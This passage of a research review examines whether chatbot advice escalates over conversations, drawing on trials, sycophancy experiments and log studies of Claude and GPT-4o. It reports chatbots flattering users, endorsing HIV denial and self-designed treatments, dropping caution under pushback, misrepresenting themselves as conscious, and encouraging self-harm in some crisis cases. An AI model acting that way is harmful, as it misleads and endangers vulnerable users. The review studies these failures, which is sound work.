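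The trial suggests that people follow high-stakes advice as readily as low-stakes advice. An AI model rated the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. People followed more than 60% of the advice rated as high or very high stakes. The researchers estimated that people followed advice less often when the stakes were higher, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that developers need to provide strong safeguards, because users don't rely on a chatbot less when more depends on its advice.

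However, stakes in this sense differ from severity on the 0-to-5 scale. Advice to leave a job would count as high stakes even if it were excellent. The rating instructions list money, relationships, work, legal obligations, time, emotions and publicity as risk factors, but not physical injury. Advice to take a supplement that interacts badly with a medicine could rate as low stakes because taking a pill is quick and cheap.

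The participants also had little chance to follow dangerous advice, because a second AI model screened every reply and GPT-4o rewrote any flagged as harmful before the person saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and found that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These figures leave out any harmful replies that the filter missed. The filter was trained on ratings from doctors, counsellors and career coaches, who often disagreed about how harmful the advice was.

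People were more likely to follow advice that they later described as surprising. A surprising suggestion is often one the user hadn't thought of, so this suggests that people don't automatically resist a chatbot with a positive lead. The evidence is weak because the study didn't assign people to receive surprising or unsurprising advice. An overall measure of the chatbot's sycophancy had no clear link with whether people followed the advice, but in a later exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow it.

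Following the personal advice apparently didn't make people better off than talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had received personal advice scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a measure of well-being that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. About 6% to 8% of people in each group, including the hobby group, had become meaningfully more depressed or anxious. People who followed the personal advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of hobby advice. So people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

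The trial therefore gives good evidence that a single conversation can influence what people say they do, but almost none about what they would do with advice that could injure them.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

Reported cases often involve a chatbot that supports the user's plan. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of such support in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments were about quarrels, for example with friends or relatives, rather than health or pests.

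In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes. The disputes came from posts on Reddit, a discussion site, whose users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or critical. The researchers checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

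All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the sycophantic group's average rating minus the critical group's.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
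| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which was the most realistic of the three. This may be because people know more about their own conflicts than a chatbot can tell them, and usually already have an opinion about them. Even so, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale after eight turns is substantial.

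Participants rated the agreeable replies higher in quality, trusted their source more, and, in the live chat, said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions. A user who returns gives the chatbot more chances to approve a bolder plan, but the experiments measured only the intention to return.

Agreement affected people's judgement by about the same amount whether they believed a chatbot or a person had written the reply, although they trusted a supposedly human adviser more and rated its replies higher. The effect is therefore not limited to AI. An agreeable friend might well have it too, though friends are presumably less agreeable on average. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

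The experiments can't show whether agreement made people more certain or criticism made them less certain, because there was no neutral group. For example, if people's certainty started at 4.5 and ended at 5.0 after agreement and 4.0 after criticism, the two groups would differ by one point, but only half of that would come from agreement. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval, so a chatbot that just answers a question may seem to endorse the plan behind it.

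*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a design with a baseline, in which participants stated how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were before the researchers assigned them to a chatbot. After a brief conversation, people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain if the chatbot was sycophantic, and less so if it challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. The work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

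People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Users who can't see a bias are unlikely to correct for it. Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, and found that the facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made the chatbots more enjoyable. A chatbot that stops complimenting users but still selects facts that suit them might therefore be less enjoyable but not much safer.

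### Why an extreme opinion is not a dangerous choice

In attitude research, "extreme" usually means far from the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, someone who moves from 70 to 80 becomes more extreme by the same amount as someone who moves from 30 to 20, because both go from 20 to 30 points away from neutral.

Suppose the scale measures support for using poison against rats. A woman who moves from 30 to 20 now holds a more extreme opinion but is more likely to choose a safer method. A man whose support stays at 70 may still accept advice to use a far more toxic product than he had in mind at the start.

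Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' ratings measure how justified people feel, and feeling justified isn't always dangerous. A patient who becomes more certain that she was right to see a doctor is safer for it. Greater certainty is risky when the plan is risky, such as continuing a fast despite dizziness. Someone certain of a risky plan may also ask for something stricter next time, which would connect these experiments to escalation, but neither team measured what people asked for next.

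*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also tests the selective-evidence explanation in an experiment where 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn impartially from the true rule discovered it about five times as often. The results support this explanation, but the participants had no cherished beliefs about the puzzle and nothing to lose by getting it wrong.

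### Facts lost between the user and the model

A chatbot can also lead people to a bad decision without agreeing with anything they say. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what condition might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they normally would.

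When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%, which was no better than people who used other sources.

Most of the models' medical knowledge therefore didn't make it into users' final answers. Users often described the symptoms incompletely, and when a model suggested the right condition among others, they didn't always recognise it or include it in their answer. The loss was much larger for naming conditions than for choosing what to do, partly because the models were only moderately good at the second task to begin with.

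The same losses could make advice more severe over a conversation. For example, a reply to the woman giving up salt might mention in passing that salt substitutes can be dangerous with some medicines. She may not realise that this applies to her, and later replies may build on her plan as though she had considered the warning. Bean and colleagues scored the final decisions, not the severity of each reply, so their results can't show how often this happens.

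The experiment also shows why tests with complete, well-written questions may overstate how safe a chatbot is when people use it. But the participants were not ill. A person in pain may describe it better than someone working from a page of text, and may try harder to get the answer right. The three models are also out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. That would help with the facts that users leave out, but users would still have to act on the right part of the reply.

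### Conversations that weakened false beliefs

Conversation with a chatbot can also make beliefs less extreme. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that people who talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed became less sure of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The same researchers have since tried to find out why. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who had each named a conspiracy theory they believed and given their reasons. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued against it, and rated it again straight afterwards. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2. In both, the researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the conversation.

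| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Users told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
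| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The unrelated conversations show that the fall wasn't just a tendency for high ratings to drop when people rate something twice. In the first experiment, only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. The other differences there are too small to interpret, because the experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

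The effect also appeared among people with strong beliefs and people with less trust in AI. Participants who considered the theory very important to their worldview lowered their ratings by 8 points on average in the versions that used facts. When the researchers pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, people with below-average trust in AI showed an effect of 10.7 points relative to those who had discussed something else.

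In these results, as in those of Rathje and colleagues, it was mainly facts that changed people's minds. One-sided facts in the user's favour increased extremity, and facts that went against the user reduced belief. The chatbot's friendliness and the length of the conversation seem to matter less. In the second experiment, a single message had roughly 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the true share could plausibly be from 58% to 101%.

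This counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot inevitably makes people more extreme. If a chatbot gave a man who blames gluten for his headaches a good account of the evidence against his theory, he would probably become less sure of it, perhaps after a single reply, and might give up the idea of a stricter diet.

However, the researchers had told the models to argue against the user's belief. People asking a chatbot for diet tips don't usually give it that instruction, and their question may only imply the belief it would need to challenge. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can moderate a user's belief when instructed to, but not that it would do so by default.

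The effect was also partial. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered the average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. Of the people who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it. A fall of 15 points is a real improvement for a conspiracy theory about a distant event, but someone deciding whether to stop a medicine may still act on a belief of 66 that it is harmful.

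### Trials of diet chatbots

There is much less evidence about diets themselves. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a language model for dietary coaching. Eighty-one people completed seven weeks with a chatbot that read their food diaries and told them how their intake compared with their goals.

The 26 people in the first group received pre-written messages. The 27 in the second group received messages that a small version of Llama 3 had reworded to make them more varied. The 28 in the third group could also describe a problem, such as eating under stress, to a counselling feature. Its model, trained on examples checked by experts, responded with understanding and comfort, then asked permission before making a suggestion.

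The language model made little difference. The average gap between what people ate and their calorie goal shrank from 26.7% to 23.4% in the counselling group and from 22.0% to 21.3% in the group with fixed messages. The difference between these changes was not statistically significant. Of 18 comparisons covering calories and five nutrients, only one, for carbohydrates, was significant, and about one would be expected by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. Mood didn't change significantly either. Participants in all three groups wrote to the chatbot less and less.

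These results are neutral, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether having one is better than having none. Li and colleagues cite other phone-based health programmes that people did stick with, including text-message programmes for stroke patients and smokers. Fixed messages like these can't become more extreme than what their writers wrote.

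The trial offers little evidence about escalation, because the researchers designed the chatbot to prevent it. The chatbot couldn't recommend meals, though many participants wanted it to, and each counselling session ended after one suggestion. Li and colleagues explain that a trial of an open-ended chatbot that could answer any question "would have been too dangerous to be allowed". People use such chatbots at home for advice on food, so the ethics rules kept the trial from testing the risk that matters most here.

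Even with the restricted version, one participant objected to a reply about snacking as a way to fuel the body, because it might encourage unhealthy habits. The model was offering comfort, as intended. The risk would be trivial for most people, but the reply shows how a supportive tone can turn into approval even when experts have checked the training examples.

### Short conversations with paid volunteers

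Most of these experiments were short. Cheng and colleagues used conversations of eight turns, or about 16 messages. In the staged conversation about antidepressants, the chatbot didn't give its schedule for reducing the drug until message 97, so an experiment of that length would have ended long before the most dangerous advice appeared. Sam Nelson's conversations allegedly became more dangerous over many months.

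In the recent paper *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that followed a representative American sample for three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots gave people emotional support straight away, but over time dealing with other people felt harder and less satisfying. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better. If people who feel this way also consult friends and doctors less, they lose a check on bad advice. However, the experiments measured how people felt about their relationships, not how risky their actions were.

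Many of the participants came from websites that pay people to take part in research. They may be more or less likely than ordinary users to report following a chatbot's advice. They may take the conversation less seriously than someone who is desperate to lose weight or get rid of rats, but they may also say they followed the advice to please the researchers. In the UK trial, younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following it. If these groups are also more common among people who consult chatbots on their own, the share who follow the advice could be higher in real life.

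Few of the participants were especially vulnerable. Luettgau and colleagues studied the general population rather than patients. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. These precautions are sensible but exclude people with eating disorders, addictions or delusions, for whom escalation could be most dangerous.

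Samples of this size also miss rare harms. If a conversation seriously harmed one user in 5,000, a trial of 2,302 participants would have about a 63% chance of finding no such case. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 20,000 people harmed. The trial found no serious harm, which is reassuring about the typical user, but a large number of people could still be injured overall. The filter makes the result even less informative.

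Most of the outcomes were self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether they had followed the advice but didn't check. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise and analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in imagined disputes. In these messages, 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. Writing an apology is closer to actual behaviour than reporting willingness to apologise, but nobody sent the messages. Li and colleagues had participants record what they ate in food diaries for seven weeks. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot's increasingly severe advice leads people to stop a prescribed medicine or buy a stronger pesticide.

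## What records of real conversations show

Unlike the participants in these experiments, ordinary users decide what to ask a chatbot and when to stop. The largest studies of their conversations come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and holds the records of its use.

### Patterns in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. An action counts as distorted if it conflicts with the user's own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

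AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information is severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

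| Finding | Share of conversations | Expected count per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 760 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 480 |
| Signs that the user's actions had become distorted | 0.018% | 180 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | about 3,300 |

The first count is 1,000,000 × 0.00076 = 760. It isn't a count of injuries, because a user may ignore what Claude wrote or check it with somebody else. Even among the 480 people who appeared to adopt a false belief, not all came to harm.

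About 5% of conversations on healthcare and wellness had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development. These ratings don't correspond to the 0-to-5 severity scale. If a user asked for a starvation diet and Claude described one accurately, the conversation might get a low rating because it didn't distort the user's beliefs or wishes. A tarot reading about a love affair could get a moderate rating without endangering anyone.

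The ratings are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with a human labeller's on 350 judgements, and the two were within one level of each other in more than 95% of cases. This test is lenient on a four-level scale, because one rating of "moderate" and one of "severe" would count as close agreement.

Because severe cases are so rare, small errors can have a large effect on the estimated rate. Suppose 300 of a million conversations are severe, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It would flag 270 + 500 = 770 conversations, close to the published rate, and nearly two thirds would be false alarms. A check on 350 judgements is far too small to rule this out. The true rate could also be higher than the published one, since the screening model discarded about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

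Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring escalation. They sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs into 132 groups and had a model summarize each group. According to these summaries, the distortion grew during most conversations, for example by spreading to further beliefs. But each summary covers about 55 conversations on average, so a group described as "escalated" may include some that stayed level. The sample was also limited to conversations that had gone badly, which makes escalation look more common than it is.

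In most conversations where users handed moral judgements or decisions to Claude, the stakes stayed about the same. People typically came back with another quarrel to judge or another message to write.

In one group of severe conversations about health, each lasting roughly 6 to 150 exchanges, Claude endorsed dangerous medical claims, including HIV denial and treatments users had designed themselves. It dropped its caution when users objected. The users began with questions and ended with elaborate theories. This suggests positive drift with a lead near 0, because the users mostly supplied the claims and Claude approved them. Pesticides came up only as a suspected cause of illness.

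Other long health conversations took a different course. In one group, anxious people asked about their hearts, cancer or scan results, sometimes over 80 or more exchanges, and Claude kept giving them consistent information. In another, people asked Claude before eating, taking medicines or seeking care, often several times a day, and put off seeing a professional. That delay can become dangerous even if Claude's advice doesn't become more extreme.

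### A year of user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied longer-term change using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The share of risky conversations also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that fewer people rated conversations because of them and risky conversations made up more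 of the rated ones. The trend compares different conversations from month to month, so it isn't evidence that advice became riskier within any of them.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs up than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief, possibly because they hadn't noticed the mistake. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

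These ratings support the explanation that training for approval makes chatbots too permissive, but a further test complicates it. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best. Selecting from more replies made little difference to how often the selected reply took over the user's judgement. The reward model therefore neither favoured such replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

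### Requests for personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looks more directly at advice. The company filtered a million conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. Of these, a model identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest category, at 27%.

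A model classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic describes these as the two exceptions, so the rate for health was presumably closer to the average. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's replies and 9% when they didn't. This is consistent with the tests in which simulated users contradicted a model. But users may also push back more often in conversations where sycophancy is likely for other reasons, such as one-sided accounts of a quarrel.

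Anthropic then tested newer models on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each new model read the conversation as though it had written the earlier replies, and a grader assessed its next reply. Anthropic considers this a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas.

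Here a developer endorses the idea that a model's earlier replies make similar ones more likely. The test doesn't measure that effect, because Anthropic reported no comparison with fresh chats. It also doesn't show whether the advice became less risky. Some of the health conversations were about high-stakes topics, such as infant care and medicine doses. According to Anthropic, Claude acknowledged its limits in such cases and recommended human help. But some users told Claude they were asking an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

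### Nineteen people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a team of university researchers, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who believe a chatbot harmed them, many of them from a support group. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model. All 19 logs showed signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs that didn't. Typical beliefs were that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had made a great scientific discovery.

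The team drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots write, such as suicidal thoughts or a claim that the chatbot has feelings. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. In a check on 280 messages chosen at random, the model found 49 matches and the majority of human raters found 25, with only 19 in common. The model's counts may therefore be about twice as high as human counts, although 280 messages is a small sample for checking 28 codes.

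The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages according to one passage of the paper, and in more than 80% according to another. Both figures are high partly because the definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include restating what the user has just written, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which a good listener also does. It is more worrying that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

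The chatbots also responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The researchers read all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and kept 69, so false alarms are less of a problem here.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as conscious. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached to the chatbot might have both written more and expressed romantic interest more often.

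Of the 14 participants who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their record, so conversations don't seem to have simply grown longer over the months. Half of all the conversations had 14 messages or fewer.

A sample of people who came to harm can show what happened before the harm, and in what order, but not how common the harm is. Suppose all 20 people in such a sample had told a chatbot that they loved it, and 100,000 other users had done the same without coming to harm. The risk among people who declare their love would then be about 20 in 100,000, even though every harmful log contains the declaration. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, and they don't claim that their codes can identify dangerous conversations.

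### Who influenced whom

The order of the messages helps in studying lead. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from apparently the same 19 people to estimate how far each side drove the delusions. A model labelled 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as endorsing a delusion. This resembles a positive lead, but chatbots usually write longer messages, which have more room for a delusional claim.

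The researchers then built a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages are delusional, an effect that fades at a steady rate. The table uses their average estimates of the effect's initial strength and fading rate to show how much one delusional message multiplies those odds in later turns. A factor of 1 means no effect.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
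|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Users had the strongest immediate effect, but it faded quickly. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages lasted longer, and it accumulated because delusional messages often came close together. On average, this accumulated influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional, a larger effect than any of the other three influences had. A version of the statistical model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs significantly worse.

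These results fit the explanation that treats the conversation as evidence. However, Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove cause, because it only shows which messages tend to come first. A user's worsening illness could produce more delusional messages on both sides. Conversations also tend to stay on one subject, so a discussion of conscious machines will contain related claims for many turns, regardless of who influences whom. The labelling may have added to the effect, because the model that marked each message was also given the three before it, and a delusional message among those could have made it more likely to mark the next one as delusional.

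### The difficulty of estimating a rate

Estimating how often health advice escalates requires knowing how often people ask for it. Of the 639,000 conversations in Anthropic's sample, 37,657 sought guidance, and about 27% of those were about health and wellness. That is 10,200 conversations, or 16 in every 1,000 of the full sample. The count leaves out requests for information alone, so it would include "Should I stop taking this drug?" but not "What are this drug's side effects?" Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figure is higher, at 5% to 12%, because they counted every conversation about health. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health, but this is a share of people, many of whom may have asked only once.

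Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells Claude, and its analysis of personal guidance also presents the improvements in its new models. The company did publish unflattering results, such as the 25% rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance, but outsiders can't check them against the conversations. User numbers also come from companies. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, who has reason to publicise a large audience.

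Anthropic's two health figures together give a rough idea of scale. If 16,000 in a million conversations seek health guidance and 5% of those have moderate or severe potential for distortion, that is 800 per million. But the 5% comes from a broader set of health conversations in a different season, and it measures potential distortion at any point in a conversation. The number of conversations in which the advice became more severe from one turn to the next could be much smaller, or it could be larger if many dangerous diets don't distort the user's beliefs.

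Comparing long conversations with short ones doesn't solve the problem, because people in difficulty may talk longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 ordinary users have a 1% risk of dangerous advice and 100 users in difficulty have a 20% risk, whatever the length of their conversations. If 10% of the ordinary users and 60% of those in difficulty have long conversations, the comparison looks like this:

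| Conversations | Ordinary users | Users in difficulty | Expected dangerous cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90 | 60 | 0.9 + 12 = 12.9 | 8.6% |
| Short | 810 | 40 | 8.1 + 8 = 16.1 | 1.9% |

In this example, long conversations appear more than four times as dangerous as short ones, even though length has no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people whose first messages were similar, but someone with an eating disorder may not mention it in a first message about losing weight.

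The records also usually omit the outcome. Someone who falls ill after following a diet may never return to the chat, and someone who ignored the advice has no reason to report that. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or online sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a diet that became stricter over ten conversations in ten weeks.

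None of these log studies isolates advice on diets or pest control. Anthropic includes diet in a broad health category and has no category for pests, and none of Moore and colleagues' summaries of the 19 logs centres on either subject. Other researchers couldn't fill the gap using the public material, because measuring drift in advice requires the text of every turn. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions but not the conversations. Moore and colleagues released their coding tool and its labels but are withholding the full logs to protect the participants, and Mehta and colleagues plan to release labels without the text.

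## How chatbot advice compares with that of doctors, dietitians and pest-control advisers

Records of real conversations can show that a chatbot's advice became stronger, but not whether the situation justified it. Professional standards offer a way to judge that, although professionals don't always meet them.

### How professionals decide on a stronger measure

Advisers who practise integrated pest management identify the pest, monitor its numbers and act only when the numbers or the damage pass a threshold. They try non-chemical measures before pesticides. *Pesticide Safety for the Homeowner*, a guide from the University of Georgia's public advisory service, recommends much the same order to households. It advises them to check first whether they have a problem, because most insects, animals and plants on a property are harmless, and then to clean up and close gaps in the house. A pesticide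 may be justified if the pest still reaches damaging levels. The EPA, which regulates pesticides in the US, also advises householders to use pesticides only if pests are present and other methods can't control them.

If a treatment fails, the guide advises the householder to recheck the earlier steps. The householder may have misidentified the pest, missed the place where the insects live or sprayed at a bad time, rain may have washed the product off, or the product may have been too old. Pesticide resistance comes last on the list, and UGA Extension considers it unlikely around the home. The list does not include using more than the label allows.

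The pesticide label also limits what an adviser can recommend. It lists the pests the product may be used against, where it may be applied, how much to use and what protective clothing to wear. In the United States it is illegal to use a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, so a fungicide approved only for lawns and ornamental plants may not be used on vegetables. Federal law reserves some of the more hazardous products, known as restricted-use pesticides, for certified applicators and people working under their supervision.

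Dietitians and doctors follow a similar sequence. They take a history that covers illnesses, medicines, usual meals, changes in weight and any eating disorder. They look at measurements and blood tests, agree on a plan with the patient, and arrange a follow-up to check whether the patient followed the plan and whether it worked. The history can change how the same advice is judged, as it did in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study.

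### The rat and salt conversations, step by step

The table takes the two invented conversations through these steps.

| Step | Rats in the shed | Giving up salt | What a chatbot can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the problem | Look for fresh droppings, gnaw marks and gaps | Measure blood pressure again; ask about medicines and kidney disease | Inspect the shed or take a measurement |
| Check the first measure | See where the traps are and how the man set them | Go through what she actually eats | Confirm what the user reports |
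| Decide whether to intensify | Consider bait only if well-set traps have failed | Order a blood test before she tries a salt substitute | Order or carry out a test |
| Set a limit | Refuse to gas a shed that shares a wall with a house | Advise against the substitute if the test or her medicines rule it out | Withhold a restricted product |
| Answer for the outcome | Risk a complaint to the licensing body | Risk a complaint to the licensing body | Lose a licence |

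An adviser who visited the shed at turn 3 might find the traps in the middle of the floor, far from the walls that rats tend to follow. The right advice would then be to move the traps, which still scores 1, whereas the chatbot's suggestion of bait scored 2. By turn 6 the adviser would know whether the bait had worked, and would rule out gas because it could leak into the house.

In the salt conversation, the chatbot doesn't ask the woman what medicines she takes. Many salt substitutes contain potassium, which can build up to a dangerous level in people who have kidney disease or take certain common blood-pressure drugs. The chatbot can't test her blood, but it can ask about her medicines, and it can ask the man how he set his traps. Part of the gap between chatbots and professionals therefore exists because chatbots don't ask such questions, which developers could change through training.

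Other differences would remain. A photograph can replace part of an inspection, but it shows only what the user thought to photograph. A chatbot can decline to explain how to use a product, but it can't stop a shop from selling it. Professionals also face consequences that a chatbot doesn't. The California Structural Pest Control Board's *Accusation*, for example, opens a formal case against a pest-control company and individual licence holders. It contains allegations rather than findings, but the people it names can lose their right to work. A chatbot's developer may face a lawsuit, as OpenAI does over Sam Nelson's death, but usually after somebody has been badly hurt.

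### Specialists' marks for farm advice

Several tests have compared chatbots' pest advice with specialists' knowledge, mostly about farms rather than homes. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed scientists from American extension services, which are public services that advise farmers, asked four chatbots 24 questions. The page is undated, but the Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation* gives its date as March 2026. The foundation makes one of the four chatbots, ExtensionBot, which draws on extension publications.

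ChatGPT scored best, with 60%, and the others scored between 51% and 56%. The scientists gave each answer 3 points if it was excellent, 2 if good, 1 if fair and 0 if poor, so ChatGPT averaged 1.8 points (60% of 3), just short of "good". GROW compares 60% to a D− at school, which makes the answers sound worse than the scientists thought they were.

The chatbots did much worse on herbicide labels. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google Gemini scored between 19% and 33%, an average of "fair" at best, while ExtensionBot reached 43%. Most of the faults were omissions. For example, all four correctly said farmers can use clethodim, a grass killer, in alfalfa, but each left out something important, such as that some grasses survive it, and none directed the user to the label. Michael Flessner, one of the scientists, blames part of the problem on old labels still online, when the only one that matters is the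 one on the container.

Some answers were wrong. DeepSeek, for example, confidently recommended metribuzin against pigweeds that had become resistant to atrazine. The two herbicides attack the same process, so a weed that survives one may survive the other. This advice might not poison anybody, but if the treatment failed, the farmer might ask for something stronger.

Leah Fronk and Jim Ladlee of Penn State University found similarly mixed results when they asked eight platforms ten questions about growing cucumbers. Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) reports that the free version of Gemini and Grok 3 did relatively well, but other platforms gave incomplete, unclear or potentially harmful answers for local conditions. Paid versions generally did better than free ones, except for Gemini, according to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026). Fronk and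 Ladlee recommend chatbots for tasks such as identifying pests from photographs, but don't consider them reliable enough for choosing pesticides or application rates. Their review was informal, and Fronk marked the answers against her own recommendations. Penn State also launched its own chatbot, Tilva, in January 2026, so it has some interest in showing that general chatbots fall short.

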